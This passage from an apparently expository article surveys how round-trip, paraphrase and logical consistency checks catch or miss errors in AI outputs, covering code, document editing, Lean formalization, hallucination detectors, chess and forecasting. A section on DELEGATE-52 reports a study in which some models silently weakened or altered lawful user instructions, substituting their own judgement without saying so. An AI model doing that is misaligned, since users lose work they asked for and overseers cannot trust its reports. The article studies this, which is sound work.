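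The step from description back to code can also hide a bad description. Another function, "smallest_change", finds the fewest changes needed to make a list read the same backwards. A small model called InCoder apparently took the name literally and described a function that finds the fewest coins needed to make change. From this description it wrote a new function, with a variable called "coins", that happened to compute the right answer to the original problem. The new function would pass unit tests even though the description was of a different problem.

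Vallecillos Ruiz and colleagues did not measure how often the bug disappeared in the description rather than in the rewriting. The figure of 97 counts functions that came back correct at least once in several attempts, so a single round trip would hide a bug less often. Repairs were much rarer in code from real projects. GPT-4's rewritten code passed all the tests for 27 of 40 bugs in classic algorithms, but only 24 of 219 in open-source software. Models did best on standard exercises such as finding a greatest common divisor, where the function's name makes its purpose obvious.

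Larger models repaired more bugs (the correlation with size was 0.77). A more capable model may therefore be a worse choice for turning code back into text in a round-trip check, at least when it is asked for documentation, which normally states what code is meant to do. A tester could instead ask for a literal account of what each line does. Skorobogat and colleagues found that current models keep awkward phrasing when told to translate faithfully, which gives some reason to expect this to help.

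Translating the code into another programming language preserved far more bugs. Round trips through C#, C++ or Python repaired at most five of the 164 on average. Vallecillos Ruiz and colleagues attribute this to literal translation, and in the example with the two lists, the Python version did keep the division. But they tested these languages only with small models. They also tested two of those models with English, and these repaired only three and four bugs, so model size may matter more than the intermediate language.

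### Scoring each leg separately

A failed round trip usually doesn't show which step went wrong. Maveli, Vergari and Cohen (2026), in *Can LLMs Compress (and Decompress)?*, avoid this problem by using tasks with known answers in both directions. In their benchmark, RoundTripCodeEval, a model is given the code of a compression program and must work out the result without running the code. The simplest program, run-length encoding, turns "aaabb" into "three a's, two b's". Decoding must then restore the original text exactly.

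The benchmark has 250 texts and four compression methods. Maveli and colleagues tested 15 open models with between 1 and 33 billion parameters, all much weaker than the leading models of late 2026. They scored each direction separately, and always started a decoding task from a correctly encoded text. The strongest model, QwQ-32B, produced at least one right answer in five attempts this often:

| Method | Encoding | Decoding |
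|---|---|---|
| Run-length encoding | 57.6% | 53.2% |
| LZW, which builds a dictionary of repeated strings | 18.0% | 12.6% |
| Arithmetic coding, which turns a text into one fraction | 27.6% | 2.3% |
| Huffman coding, which gives common symbols shorter codes | 0% | 7.9% |

Suppose a tester used QwQ-32B's decoding to check its encoding. With arithmetic coding, the model would decode nearly every correct encoding wrongly, so the check would fail because of decoding errors. With Huffman coding, the model never encoded a text correctly, so every failed check would reflect a real encoding error. In both cases, the tester would see a text that doesn't match the original.

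The gap between the two directions remained after further training. After Maveli and colleagues trained QwQ-32B on worked examples, it reached 78.6% on arithmetic encoding but only 30.8% on decoding. Asking a model to criticise and revise its own answers helped in the first round but hardly at all after that.

Maveli and colleagues report that models often pass the forward and backward tasks separately but fail the two combined, and they conclude that the models lack a coherent understanding of the code. Part of this could result simply from combining two error rates. A model that encodes correctly 57.6% of the time and decodes correctly 53.2% of the time would get both right only 31% of the time if the two were independent. Low scores on the full round trip would be evidence of incoherence only if they were clearly below that level.

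### Editing documents and undoing the edits

Laban and colleagues built DELEGATE-52, the largest round-trip test outside translation. It covers documents from 52 professional fields, including accounting, crystallography, music notation and recipes. Each editing instruction has a matching instruction to undo it.

The experiment chains ten such round trips, so a model makes 20 edits. For each edit, the model receives the current document and some irrelevant files. After each round trip, a program written for the document's field compares the result with the original. For a recipe, it compares the ingredients and steps and ignores the formatting. A perfect editor would finish with a score of 100.

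The best three of the 19 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT 5.4, damaged or lost an average of about 25% of the content after ten round trips. GPT 5.4 scored 94.3 after one round trip and 71.5 after ten. GPT-4o, released 16 months earlier, scored 14.7 after ten.

The average combines fields with very different losses. Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* reports a loss of 19–34% for strong models over the 20 edits, but less than 1% for Python code.

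The damage was also uneven within each chain. Most round trips left the document nearly intact, but a few lowered its score by ten points or more. GPT 5.4 had one of these large failures in the first round trip in 13.9% of runs, and by the tenth in 55.2%. These failures account for about 80% of the model's total loss. A user who found the first few edits perfect would therefore have little assurance about the next one. Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the leading ones mostly altered it, which is harder to notice.

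Several things changed GPT 5.4's final score:

| Condition | Score after 20 edits |
|---|---|
| Standard experiment | 71.5 |
| No irrelevant files | 77.8 |
| Tools for running code and writing files | 68.3 |
| Document of about 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words) | 91.4 |
| Document of about 10,000 tokens | 59.9 |

When Laban and colleagues extended the chain to 100 edits, the score fell to 58.7 and was still going down. Microsoft notes that the tools in the experiment were basic and that commercial products can reduce the damage by checking each step.

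The benchmark measures whether content survives, so its scores can be too generous to the edits themselves. The language model that judged 93.8% of the editing steps to be attempts at the task also found that 16.7% of the steps were only partly done. A half-finished edit is easier to undo. Among round trips with scores of 98 or more, 9.5% of the steps were only partly done, so roughly one step in ten behind a near-perfect score had left some of the work out. The judge looked only at whether the model had tried to follow the instruction, not at whether it had done so correctly, and the true share of flawed edits may be higher. (Laban and colleagues sampled high and low scores deliberately, so the overall figures don't describe typical use.)

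They also tested whether a general measure of similarity could replace the 52 specialised comparison programs. This matters because most people who try a round trip at home have no such program. On pairs of documents of similar length, where missing text is not an obvious clue, the best general measure was GPT 5.4 acting as a judge, which explained about 22% of the variance in the specialised scores. It explained about 40% across all pairs. Language model judges tended to score damaged documents too high because the text still looked right.

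These figures show how far the measures disagree, but no human decided which was right in each case. Laban and colleagues tested the specialised programs partly by deleting known portions of a document and confirming that the score fell in proportion. That shows the programs detect missing content, but altered content is harder to detect and is the main problem with the leading models.

Many ordinary edits can't be tested with a round trip. Sorting the sections of a report destroys their original order, so the benchmark has the model save that order in a separate file first. An edit like "make this contract clearer" has no comparable fix, because many different contracts could have been the original.

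DELEGATE-52 also assumes that a model does its best to follow each instruction. *I Know Better Than You* (AlShikh, 2026) gives reason to doubt this for some newer models. AlShikh gave 15 models 145 lawful workplace instructions, such as drafting negotiated payment terms, and counted how often a model weakened or changed an instruction without saying so. Claude Opus 5.5 did this in 43% of cases and Claude Fable 5.2 in 30%, while the other 13 models averaged 5.8%. When AlShikh challenged the Claude models over 65 of these changes, they admitted in about three quarters of cases that they had substituted their own judgement.

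A round trip can miss a silent change of this kind. Suppose a user tells a model to extend a contract's payment period from 30 days to 90, but the model judges 90 days too long and writes 60. When the user tells it to restore the period to 30 days, it writes 30. The contract now matches the original, so the round trip gets a perfect score even though the model didn't follow the first instruction. Comparing the contract with that instruction after the first edit would have revealed the problem.

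### Formal statements and what they leave out

Mathematicians and AI systems increasingly write proofs in Lean, a programming language with a checker that verifies every step. The checker can confirm that a formal statement has been proved, but not that it means the same as the textbook theorem it is meant to express.

*Beyond Compilation* (2026) measures how often a formal statement compiles, meaning Lean accepts it as well formed, but doesn't match the original English. Eight AI systems translated 227 university-level statements from English into Lean. One was an agent that could use Lean's error messages to revise its work, and 87.2% of its statements compiled. But language model judges accepted only 57.7% as faithful to the English. People reviewed all the rejections and confirmed that most were real errors. At least 27% of the agent's statements that compiled were therefore wrong.

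Most of the agent's improvement in compiling came from access to Lean's error messages, but nearly half of the additional statements that compiled had the wrong meaning. A system that revises its work until it passes a check can still get the meaning wrong.

Back-translation offers a way to look for these errors. One model translates the English theorem into Lean, another translates the Lean back into English, and a judge compares the two English versions. Take a simple theorem about the natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on: if b is at most a, then (a − b) + b = a. Here are three possible translations into Lean:

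```
A   (a b : ℕ) (h : b ≤ a)             : a - b + b = a
B   (a b : ℕ)                         : a - b + b = a
C   (a b : ℕ) (h : b ≤ a) (k : b = 0) : a - b + b = a
```

Version A is faithful. Version B is false because it drops the hypothesis that b is at most a. Natural numbers cannot be negative, so Lean defines 3 − 5 as 0, which makes (3 − 5) + 5 equal to 5, not 3. Version C adds the hypothesis that b is zero, so it covers only a trivial case of the theorem.

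*Formalizing Numerical Analysis* (2026) has a rubric for judging such cases. The back-translator sees only the Lean code, never the textbook. The judge then asks whether the back-translation implies the textbook theorem, and whether the textbook theorem implies the back-translation. With an accurate back-translation the three versions should score as follows:

| Version | Implies the textbook theorem? | Follows from the textbook theorem? | Score |
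|---|---|---|---|
| A, faithful | Yes | Yes | 3 (faithful) |
| B, hypothesis dropped | Yes | No | 2 (acceptable) |
| C, hypothesis added | No | Yes | 1 (not faithful) |

A false statement can count as acceptable here because dropping a hypothesis makes a claim stronger. If somebody proves the stronger claim, the textbook theorem follows from it, and if the stronger claim is false, Lean will never accept a proof. A dropped hypothesis is therefore harmless once there is a complete proof. It does harm when people pass the statement on without a proof, for example in a collection of test problems. No system could prove version B, and one that disproved it might give the impression that the textbook was wrong.

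Version C is more dangerous to someone who relies on a finished proof. Lean would accept a short proof of it, and a reader who saw only that the proof had passed could believe it established the whole theorem.

The back-translation may not show any of this. Translated literally into English, B is the claim that (a − b) + b = a for all natural numbers a and b. That is true in ordinary arithmetic, where, for example, 3 − 5 is −2 and adding 5 gives 3. A judge who reads the minus sign in the usual way could conclude that the hypothesis was unnecessary and give B the top score. The back-translator might also recognise the theorem and add the familiar condition that b is at most a, much as the model described the buggy Java function by its purpose.

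*ASSESS* (2025), which uses back-translation to help choose among candidate Lean statements, removes one source of such guesses. It has the translating models name every theorem "my_favorite_theorem", so the name gives no hint of the intended meaning. One model then writes the back-translation, and a different one judges whether the two English versions are the same or different. This same-or-different test is stricter than the rubric. B counts as different if the back-translation is accurate and the judge interprets Lean's subtraction correctly.

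A judge's rejections become less informative as the translations improve, whatever method it uses. In *Beyond Compilation*, GPT-5.2, one of two judges, graded translations by two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. GPT-5.2 accepted 83% of each newer model's translations, compared with 21% of its own single-attempt translations. A further review found that 50 of the 54 rejections of the newer models' translations were false alarms.

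This can happen even if the judge gets no worse. Suppose it rejects 90% of wrong translations and 10% of right ones. If 30 of 100 translations are wrong, it rejects 27 wrong ones and 7 right ones, so about 79% of its rejections are justified. If only one in 100 is wrong, about 8% of its rejections are justified, and the few remaining errors are hard to find among the false alarms.

People had checked the method on the agent's translations, but Claude Opus 5.5, working with Lean, and GPT-6.1 Sol reviewed those of the newer models. Opus 5.5 therefore helped review its own translations. If it had misread a theorem while translating it, it could have misread it the same way during the review and classed a justified rejection as a false alarm.

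## Language model answers tested by rewording and scored against answer keys

Most questions have no reverse task. Nobody could work back from the answer "Paris" to the question "What is the capital of France?", because many other questions have the same answer. A tester can instead reword the question and see whether the answer changes. Several groups have tried this on questions with known answers, so they could count how many wrong answers passed the check.

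### Half a million tests

Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, ran about 560,000 tests on three models: GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and an open model called Hermes 2. The models performed four tasks:

- question answering, in which the model answers a question from a given passage;
- inference, in which it decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither ("neutral");
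- sentiment analysis, in which it scores how positive or negative a text is;
- relation extraction, in which it names the relation between two people or things in a text.

For each task, the researchers took 1,000 inputs from a public data set and altered them using 36 metamorphic relations, though not every relation suited every task. Most relations require the answer to stay the same after a change such as a paraphrase, a typing error, or a translation into another language and back. Some require it to change, for example when the keywords are removed. A program made the simple edits, and Hermes 2 wrote the more complicated ones.

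The inference task has only three possible answers, so the comparator could check whether two answers were the same. For free text, a small language model scored how similar two answers were, and a score above 0.8 counted as a match. Cho and colleagues set their thresholds so that the comparator kept 75% of the genuine violations in a trial run and discarded the rest.

In one test, GPT-4 had to decide whether a sentence implied that a man was performing. It answered "neutral" to the original wording and "follows" to a paraphrase. The first answer was right, since the man could have been playing at home. The inconsistency exposed the mistake in the second answer, but a user who had asked only the original question would have had the right answer.

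The answer key covers only the source input, so each test falls into one of four groups. Their approximate shares were:

| | Source answer right | Source answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Relation holds | 53% | 27% |
| Violation | 11% | 10% |

About 37% of the source answers were wrong. The checks flagged 27% of the wrong answers (10% of all source answers) and 17% of the right ones. Of the source answers that passed, about 34% were wrong, compared with 37% before the check. Cho and colleagues did not calculate the 27%, 17% and 34% figures, which are derived here from their rounded results.

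### What a pass is worth within one task

Even this small gain comes largely from mixing four different tasks. Cho and colleagues also give the four shares for each task, and the same division (again not theirs) produces this table:

| Task | Wrong before the check | Wrong after a pass | Wrong answers flagged | Right answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 24% | 24% | 13% | 12% |
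| Inference | 29% | 28% | 21% | 18% |
| Sentiment analysis | 18% | 18% | 28% | 27% |
| Relation extraction | 87% | 86% | 34% | 31% |

Within a task, passing the rewording test hardly changes the chance that an answer is wrong. The original figures are whole percentages, so differences of a point or two are not meaningful.

The pooled result looked better mainly because relation extraction had both the most wrong answers and the most violations. Without relation extraction, the checks flagged 18% of wrong answers and 17% of right ones. For a user who wants to know whether the source answer is right, that is little better than flagging answers at random.

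This result doesn't establish how well rewording works in general. The scoring doesn't check the follow-up answer against the key, so a violation that exposes an error there counts against the check, even though a developer looking for faults would want to find it. Some tasks also have several right answers. In the relation extraction data set, a text often has more than one correct relation. David Bowie, for example, is both the singer and the author of "Space Oddity". The researchers picked one relation at random as the key, so many of the 87% of answers marked wrong were probably right.

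The figures also describe only one relation at a time, so a user who tried ten rewordings and counted the disagreements might learn more than the average single test suggests. The models are old, too, and the version of GPT-4 dates from November 2023.

How often the models failed depended heavily on the relation tested. When the testers swapped two names whose relationship works in only one direction, such as parent and child, the models failed to reverse the predicted relationship in 80% of tests. One logical relation for inference required that if A implies B and B implies C, the model must not say that A contradicts C. The models violated it in fewer than 1% of 3,013 tests, although 27% of the source answers were wrong.

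Violation rates were somewhat more useful for comparing the three models. GPT-4 had the lowest rate (14%) and the fewest wrong source answers (26%). Llama 3.1 and Hermes 2 had violation rates of 18% and 21%, but both were wrong 36% of the time. Using violation rates to compare tasks would be misleading, because sentiment analysis had about twice the violation rate of question answering (25% against 12%) but fewer wrong answers.

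Terragni calls the results "a mixed bag". He recommends that companies rerun such tests whenever they change a model or its instructions, and watch for a shift in the violation rate. A steady number of false alarms does little harm here, because companies are looking for a change in the rate rather than for individual wrong answers.

### Where false alarms come from

The researchers based their figure of 62% genuine violations on a sample of three reported violations for each combination of model, task and relation. They sampled every combination equally, so the figure is not quite the rate a user would see in practice, where the relations with the most violations would make up a larger share of the total. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) describe their testing tool in *LLMORPH* and put the share of false alarms at 0% to 70%, depending on the relation and the task.

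The most common cause was a bad rewording. A relation that simulates typing errors turned "What is the capital of Chile?" into "What is the apitpul of Chile?", which is no longer clearly the same question. In other cases, an edit that should have changed the answer changed too little. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) reports a subtler case from a multiple-choice test. The question was "Which two terms are used to describe weather?", and one option was "wind direction and amount of erosion". The paraphrase, "how much erosion occurs and which way the wind blows", has the same meaning but is no longer a pair of terms.

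Whether a rewording is harmless can also depend on the task. "What's the tallest building?" and "What's the highest building?" should get the same answer. But changing "The movie was great" to "The movie was superb" may rightly raise a sentiment score, even though the words are close synonyms.

Most of the false alarms caused by the comparator came from the two tasks with free-form answers. In question answering, 31% of the false alarms arose because the comparator did not match "unknown" with an equivalent reply. In relation extraction, 24% arose because two different answers were both correct. For example, Charles II was both the son and the successor of Charles I. Inference had no false alarms of this kind because its answers are fixed labels, and sentiment analysis had few because its answers are numbers.

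Language models also vary from run to run, so a violation can be an accident, but one that recurs is not necessarily real. Cho and colleagues repeated all 99,099 tests that had produced a violation, nine more times each. Of these violations, 62% occurred in most of the ten runs and 28% in all ten. Among those that the researchers had read, 21% of the genuine violations and 23% of the false alarms occurred every time. The figure was 46% for false alarms caused by a bad rewording, since the same bad question kept getting a different answer. Repetition is better at removing false alarms caused by the comparator, because a slightly different answer often happens to match.

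The violations prove only a small part of the errors. They occurred in 18% of tests, and if 62% of them were genuine, the minimum error rate is between 5% and 6%. According to the answer keys, 37% of the source answers were wrong.

### Hallucination detectors

A hallucination is a fluent but false statement by a language model. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), a survey, distinguishes detectors that ask the same question repeatedly from detectors that reword it. Yang, Al Mamun and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models with Metamorphic Relations*, reword the answer instead. Their detector, MetaQA, uses only the model under test:

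1. The model answers in a short sentence, such as "Baseball is the most popular sport in Japan."
2. It writes several sentences with the same meaning, and several that deny it, such as "The most popular sport in Japan is not baseball."
3. In separate checks, it judges whether each sentence is true, with "Yes", "No" or "Not sure".
4. The detector adds 1 for each restatement the model rejects and each denial it accepts, adds ½ for each "Not sure", and divides the total by the number of sentences. A score of 0.5 or more counts as a hallucination.

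Suppose there are five restatements and five denials. The model rejects two of the restatements, accepts one denial and is unsure about another. The score is (2 + 1 + ½)/10 = 0.35, so the answer passes, even though the model has contradicted itself three times.

Yang and colleagues tested the detector on three sets of questions. TruthfulQA contains questions that invite common misconceptions, HotpotQA requires combining several facts, and FreshQA contains questions about facts that may change or rest on false premises. Precision is the share of flagged answers that were really wrong, and recall is the share of wrong answers that the detector flagged. The results for GPT-4o were as follows, with a last column that can be calculated from the other three:

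| Questions | Wrong before the check | Precision | Recall | Wrong after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 18% | 74% | 46% | 11% |
| HotpotQA | 28% | 76% | 58% | 15% |
| FreshQA | 17% | 60% | 47% | 10% |

Passing is considerably stronger evidence of a correct answer here than in the experiment by Cho and colleagues, though the comparison is inexact because the questions and models differ. MetaQA has two advantages: it tests the answer that the user already has, and it combines many small tests of that answer. With the ten tests that Yang and colleagues recommend, an error in one follow-up affects only a tenth of the score. Even so, about half of GPT-4o's wrong answers passed, and at least a quarter of the alarms were false.

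MetaQA did better than SelfCheckGPT, which asks the same question repeatedly and found 31% of GPT-4o's errors on average. With the older GPT-3.5, MetaQA's average recall was higher, at 69%, and its precision was lower, at 62%.

This experiment also shows how much a detector's score depends on the answer key. While reading the models' replies, the researchers found many correct answers missing from TruthfulQA's key and some listed answers that were out of date. They updated 238 of its 817 questions. One question asks for cities with more rainfall than Seattle, and the original key omitted Chicago, a correct answer. That key would have penalized a detector for accepting "Chicago", treating the answer as a missed hallucination.

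*Is This Your Final Answer?* (2026) measures how well agreement across paraphrases separates right answers from wrong ones, without choosing a threshold. In a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, the right one had the higher agreement 70% of the time for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 76% for Llama 3.1 405B, compared with 50% by chance. That is useful for deciding which answers to read first, and much better than asking the models how confident they were (51% and 58%). Rewording had no clear advantage over simply repeating the question, which scored 74% and 75%.

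In their survey, Zheng and colleagues describe other detectors that try to disturb the model more. DrHall makes the model reach the answer by different routes, such as reasoning step by step or working in another language, then corrects the answer by vote. Drowzee takes facts from sources such as Wikipedia and uses logical rules to derive new questions with known answers. MetaRAG splits an answer into single claims, writes restatements and denials of each, and compares them with retrieved documents. Because Drowzee and MetaRAG use outside sources, they can detect an error that the model repeats consistently, provided that the source covers it.

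### Consistent hallucination

The survey by Zheng and colleagues uses the term *consistent hallucination* for a false statement that a model gives confidently however the question is worded. Paraphrase checks miss these errors because the answers agree.

*Rethinking Hallucinations* (Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi, 2026) gives a medical example. A woman who is 28 weeks pregnant has a fever and joint pain, and her doctors test her for Lyme disease. Two versions of Llama 3 had to choose a drug from a list, and both chose wrongly. When the researchers shuffled the options, the first version kept changing its choice, which would have warned a user. The second, which Meta had trained to follow instructions, kept choosing tetracycline, although it has known risks in pregnancy and another option, amoxicillin, does not.

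To find out how common each kind of error is, Ganesh and colleagues tested 16 open models on eight sets of questions. They varied the prompt and called an answer stable if two randomly chosen prompts produced the same answer at least 80% of the time. On Med-HALT, a set of medical questions, Llama 2's accuracy stayed at about 35%, varying by less than half a percentage point across prompts, even though its answers to about 60% of the questions changed at least once.

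Most of the errors on TruthfulQA were stable, while many of those on Med-HALT were not. This fits the design of TruthfulQA, which consists of misconceptions that a model could have learned from the web. But part of the difference may come from the method. The researchers shuffled the answer options for Med-HALT, while for TruthfulQA they only reordered the worked examples before the question. A larger change to the TruthfulQA prompts might have made some of the "stable" errors vary.

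Ganesh and colleagues also tested four common detection scores, including a version of SelfCheckGPT. On TruthfulQA, none of the scores differed significantly between right and wrong answers, but all four differed between stable and unstable ones. They conclude that such methods detect consistency rather than correctness. On Med-HALT and a third dataset drawn from Wikipedia, three of the four scores differed between right and wrong answers. So their conclusion applies most strongly where a model has learned something false, and less where it is guessing.

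Giving the models documents to consult increased the number of stable right answers. It also made many stable errors unstable, because different wordings of a question retrieved different documents. This helps paraphrase checks somewhat, since errors that vary can show up as disagreements between answers.

*The Detectability Gap* (2026) likewise finds that confidently repeated errors are a distinct group and harder to detect. The questions that produce them vary by model. One model may be consistently wrong about a question on which another is only unsure, so a tester cannot prepare one list of these questions that works for every model.

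### Reversed questions

Reversing a question can expose errors that paraphrasing it misses. A model that answers "no" regardless of the facts would pass any number of paraphrase tests on "Is X larger than Y?" But it would also answer "no" to "Is Y larger than X?", and both answers can be right only if X and Y are equal.

In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) gave 4,834 such pairs to 15 models and one baseline model. The questions compared details such as film release dates and the locations of places. The models had to reason step by step before answering, so the experiment also showed how they justified contradictory answers.

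One pair of questions compared the Ajay River in India with the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. Asked whether the river lies south of the salt flat, Gemini 2.5 Flash reasoned that India is in the northern hemisphere and Argentina in the southern, and correctly said no. Asked whether the salt flat lies south of the river, it argued that "south of" has no meaningful sense for places on different continents, and again said no. Each argument looks reasonable on its own. Over 200 attempts at each question, the model said no to the first 99% of the time and to the second 63%.

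The researchers took ten answers to each question and counted a pair only if it met three conditions:

- the model was right at least 50 percentage points more often on one question than on the other;
- across all questions of that type, it leaned towards "yes" or towards "no";
- it did worse on the question whose right answer went against that lean.

The rate was 13% for GPT-4o-mini, 7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 0.37% for DeepSeek R1. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it was 0.04% (two pairs) with a short time to reason and slightly higher with a much longer one. Given more time, the model reasoned its way to a yes or a no on questions it had often declined to answer for lack of information.

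In about half of the flagged pairs for a typical model, the facts changed. The model might give one release date for a film in the first answer and a different one in the second, with each date supporting the answer it appeared in. In another 18%, the facts stayed the same but the argument changed, as in Gemini's answers about the river. Arcuschin and colleagues suspect that the models often lean towards an answer first and then build a justification. They found signs of this in the models' internal activity before the reasoning began, but call the evidence preliminary. A change of wording could also simply lead a model to recall different facts.

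Yes-or-no answers are easy to compare, so most of the risk of false alarms came from ambiguous questions. An early version of the experiment gave rates between 3.2% and 19.6%. After five rounds of removing ambiguous questions, the rates fell to between 0.04% and 13.5%. Most of the apparent faults of the best models in the early version were due to the questions.

A low contradiction rate also doesn't mean that a model is more accurate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended reasoning was about as accurate on these questions as the earlier Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but it gave four times as many contradictory pairs of answers (1.84% against 0.45%). Reversing a question exposes only errors that depend on its order. If a model has the release order of two films wrong, it can answer both versions consistently and be wrong both times.

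### Logical rewording and newer models

The leading models of 2026 make fewer mistakes on simple questions, which changes what a violation means. Gu and Chen (2026), in *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, ran their tests in April 2026. They wrote 350 short logic questions and four variants of each. One original gives a rule, that rain makes the ground wet, and a fact, that it is raining. The question is then "Is the ground wet?" Its variants include:

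- **Contrapositive:** the rule becomes "If the ground is not wet, then it is not raining."
- **Double negation:** the question becomes "Is it NOT the case that the ground is NOT wet?"
- **Reversed answer:** the question becomes "Is the ground not wet?", and the right answer is now no.
- **Passive voice:** the question becomes "Is the ground made wet?"

Gu and Chen counted a model as consistent on a question only if it answered the original and all four variants correctly:

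| Model | Originals right | All five right | Contrapositive | Passive voice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 98.9% | 60.3% | 72.4% | 98.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.9% | 86.6% | 93.8% | 98.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.1% | 86.9% | 92.8% | 94.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.9% | 89.4% | 95.9% | 94.3% |
| o4-mini | 98.6% | 96.9% | 98.6% | 99.7% |

Switching to the passive voice, the variant closest to an ordinary paraphrase, rarely changed an answer. Variants that moved or added a "not" changed answers more often, especially for GPT-5.4-mini.

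Nearly all of these violations would mislead someone checking a single answer. GPT-5.4-mini answered 346 of the 350 original questions correctly, but it got at least one variant wrong for 135 of those 346. A user who tried all four variants would have had reason to doubt 39% of the correct answers. Of the 139 questions with any error, at most four, or about 3%, had a wrong original answer. The relation is exact and the violations are real, but the error is almost always in the answer to a variant.

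*Hallucination-R1* (2026) focuses on questions that a model answers correctly in the original wording and wrongly in a paraphrase. It and similar work treat such cases as knowledge that the model has but doesn't apply reliably. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) counts how often a model is right on at least one paraphrase, and warns that a high score does not imply reliability. If a user gets three different answers to three wordings, one of them may well be right, but she can't tell which from the wordings alone.

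More reasoning made GPT-5.4-mini more consistent and slightly less accurate. Its consistency score across all five versions rose from 60.3% to 85.4%, while its score on the originals fell from 98.9% to 96.0%. With more reasoning, GPT-5.4's accuracy on the originals fell by six points but its consistency score stayed at 86.6%, so comparing the two settings by consistency alone would have missed the drop in accuracy.

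That second fall came almost entirely from questions about "all" and "some". With more reasoning, GPT-5.4 answered "Cannot be determined" to 119 of the 250 versions of these questions, and it was wrong every time. It gave that answer to 38 of 50 double negations but only 24 of 50 originals, so comparing the versions would have revealed many of the errors. The comparison would have missed them all if the model had given the same answer to every version of a question. Asking the opposite question does not help either, because if the facts leave a question open, they leave its opposite open too. A model that always answered "Cannot be determined" would satisfy every relation in the benchmark, so its errors could be found only by checking the answer key.

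## Logical checks on predictions that cannot yet be verified

Testers can't yet check some AI outputs against known answers. They have to wait until 2035 to score a forecast about 2035, and no human can reliably correct a chess engine that plays better than every human. But testers can still check whether a model's answers could all be right together. For example, a model that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the football World Cup must, to be consistent, give the team at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) applied rules like this to chess, forecasting and legal decisions.

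### Symmetry in chess

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source chess engine that plays far above human level. It rates every position from −1 (the player to move will lose) to 1 (that player will win), with 0 for a draw. An amateur can't tell whether a rating of 0.3 is right, but can often see that two positions must have the same rating. Fluri and colleagues used four such relations:

- **Board transformations:** in a position without pawns or castling, rotating or reflecting the board changes nothing about the game.
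- **Recommended moves:** the rating should stay nearly the same after the engine plays the move it considers best.
- **Forced moves:** if a player has only one legal move, making it cannot change who is winning.
- **Position mirroring:** if White and Black exchange their set-ups, each side takes over the other's prospects.

They tested the board transformations on 200,000 randomly generated positions and each of the other relations on 400,000 positions from a database of games. The table shows how often the two ratings differed by more than a given amount.

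| Relation | More than 0.05 | More than 0.25 | More than 0.5 | More than 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board transformations | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% | 0.02% |
| Recommended moves | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% | 0.01% |
| Forced moves | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| Position mirroring | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% | 0% |

Leela fails the first check on one position in five or one in 5,000, depending on the threshold. The rare large failures matter most. In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move it gave Black no chance, because the move let White force checkmate.

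Random sampling is a slow way to find such positions. Fluri and colleagues also used a genetic algorithm, which keeps the positions with the largest discrepancies and varies them to make new ones. With the engine searching 1,600 nodes (possible continuations) per position, discrepancies above 0.75 appeared in 0.01% of positions under random sampling and 0.09% under the genetic algorithm. Two repeat runs gave 0.08% and 0.2%. The algorithm found fewer small discrepancies than random sampling did (about 9% of positions against 15%), so its advantage was specific to serious ones. A failure rate measured on random positions is therefore a poor guide to what a deliberate search could find.

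More computation reduced failures, but slowly. When the engine searched eight times as many nodes, failures fell by a factor of 3 to 6.6, or roughly a third to a half for each doubling of the search.

### Early forecasts and bail decisions

Fluri and colleagues tested GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 on 380 forecasting questions, most about the years after 2024. They scored each consistency violation from 0 to 1 and called it strong if it exceeded 0.2. For example, a model that gives an event a 40% chance and its negation an 85% chance has a violation of 0.25.

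| Rule | GPT-3.5-turbo, strong violations | GPT-4, strong violations |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its negation add up to 100% | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Paraphrases get the same forecast | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Running totals and records move only one way | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% |

The third rule covers quantities that cannot fall over time, such as the number of people who will have climbed Mount Everest by a given year. Bayes' rule requires that, for two events A and B, the chance of B times the chance of A given B equal the chance of A times the chance of B given A. GPT-4 was much better than its predecessor on the three simple rules but hardly better on Bayes' rule. Random variation explains only a small part of the inconsistency, since the researchers saw less than a fifth as many strong violations when they repeated identical questions instead of paraphrasing them.

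They then told GPT-4 to write down the opposite of each question and answer both together. Strong negation violations fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but paraphrase violations rose from 12.5% to 17.3% and Bayes violations from 58.8% to 68.6%. With only 104 paraphrase questions and 51 sets for Bayes' rule, the increases may be due to chance, but there is no sign that reducing negation violations also reduced the other two kinds.

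In the legal experiment, GPT-3.5-turbo decided whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects drawn from real criminal records. Fluri and colleagues made ten variants of each record, all clearly better or worse than the original. In 78 cases (5%), the model refused bail on the original record but granted it on a worse one. This low rate doesn't show that the decisions were just, because a model can apply an unjust rule consistently. Fluri and colleagues think the rate was low because each record contained only a few facts, so the model could apply a simple rule.

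A second legal model predicted whether the European Court of Human Rights would find a violation in a case. Rewording a randomly chosen fact rarely changed its prediction, but rewording the fact it weighted most heavily flipped half of its "no violation" predictions. As with chess, the measured failure rate depended on how hard the tester searched for failures.

### Ten rules of probability

Two of the same researchers extended the forecasting experiment a year later. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, used ten rules. Write F(P) for the probability that a forecaster gives to an event P:

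| Rule | What the forecasts must satisfy |
|---|---|
| Negation | F(P) + F(not P) = 1 |
| Paraphrase | F(P) = F(Q), if P and Q mean the same |
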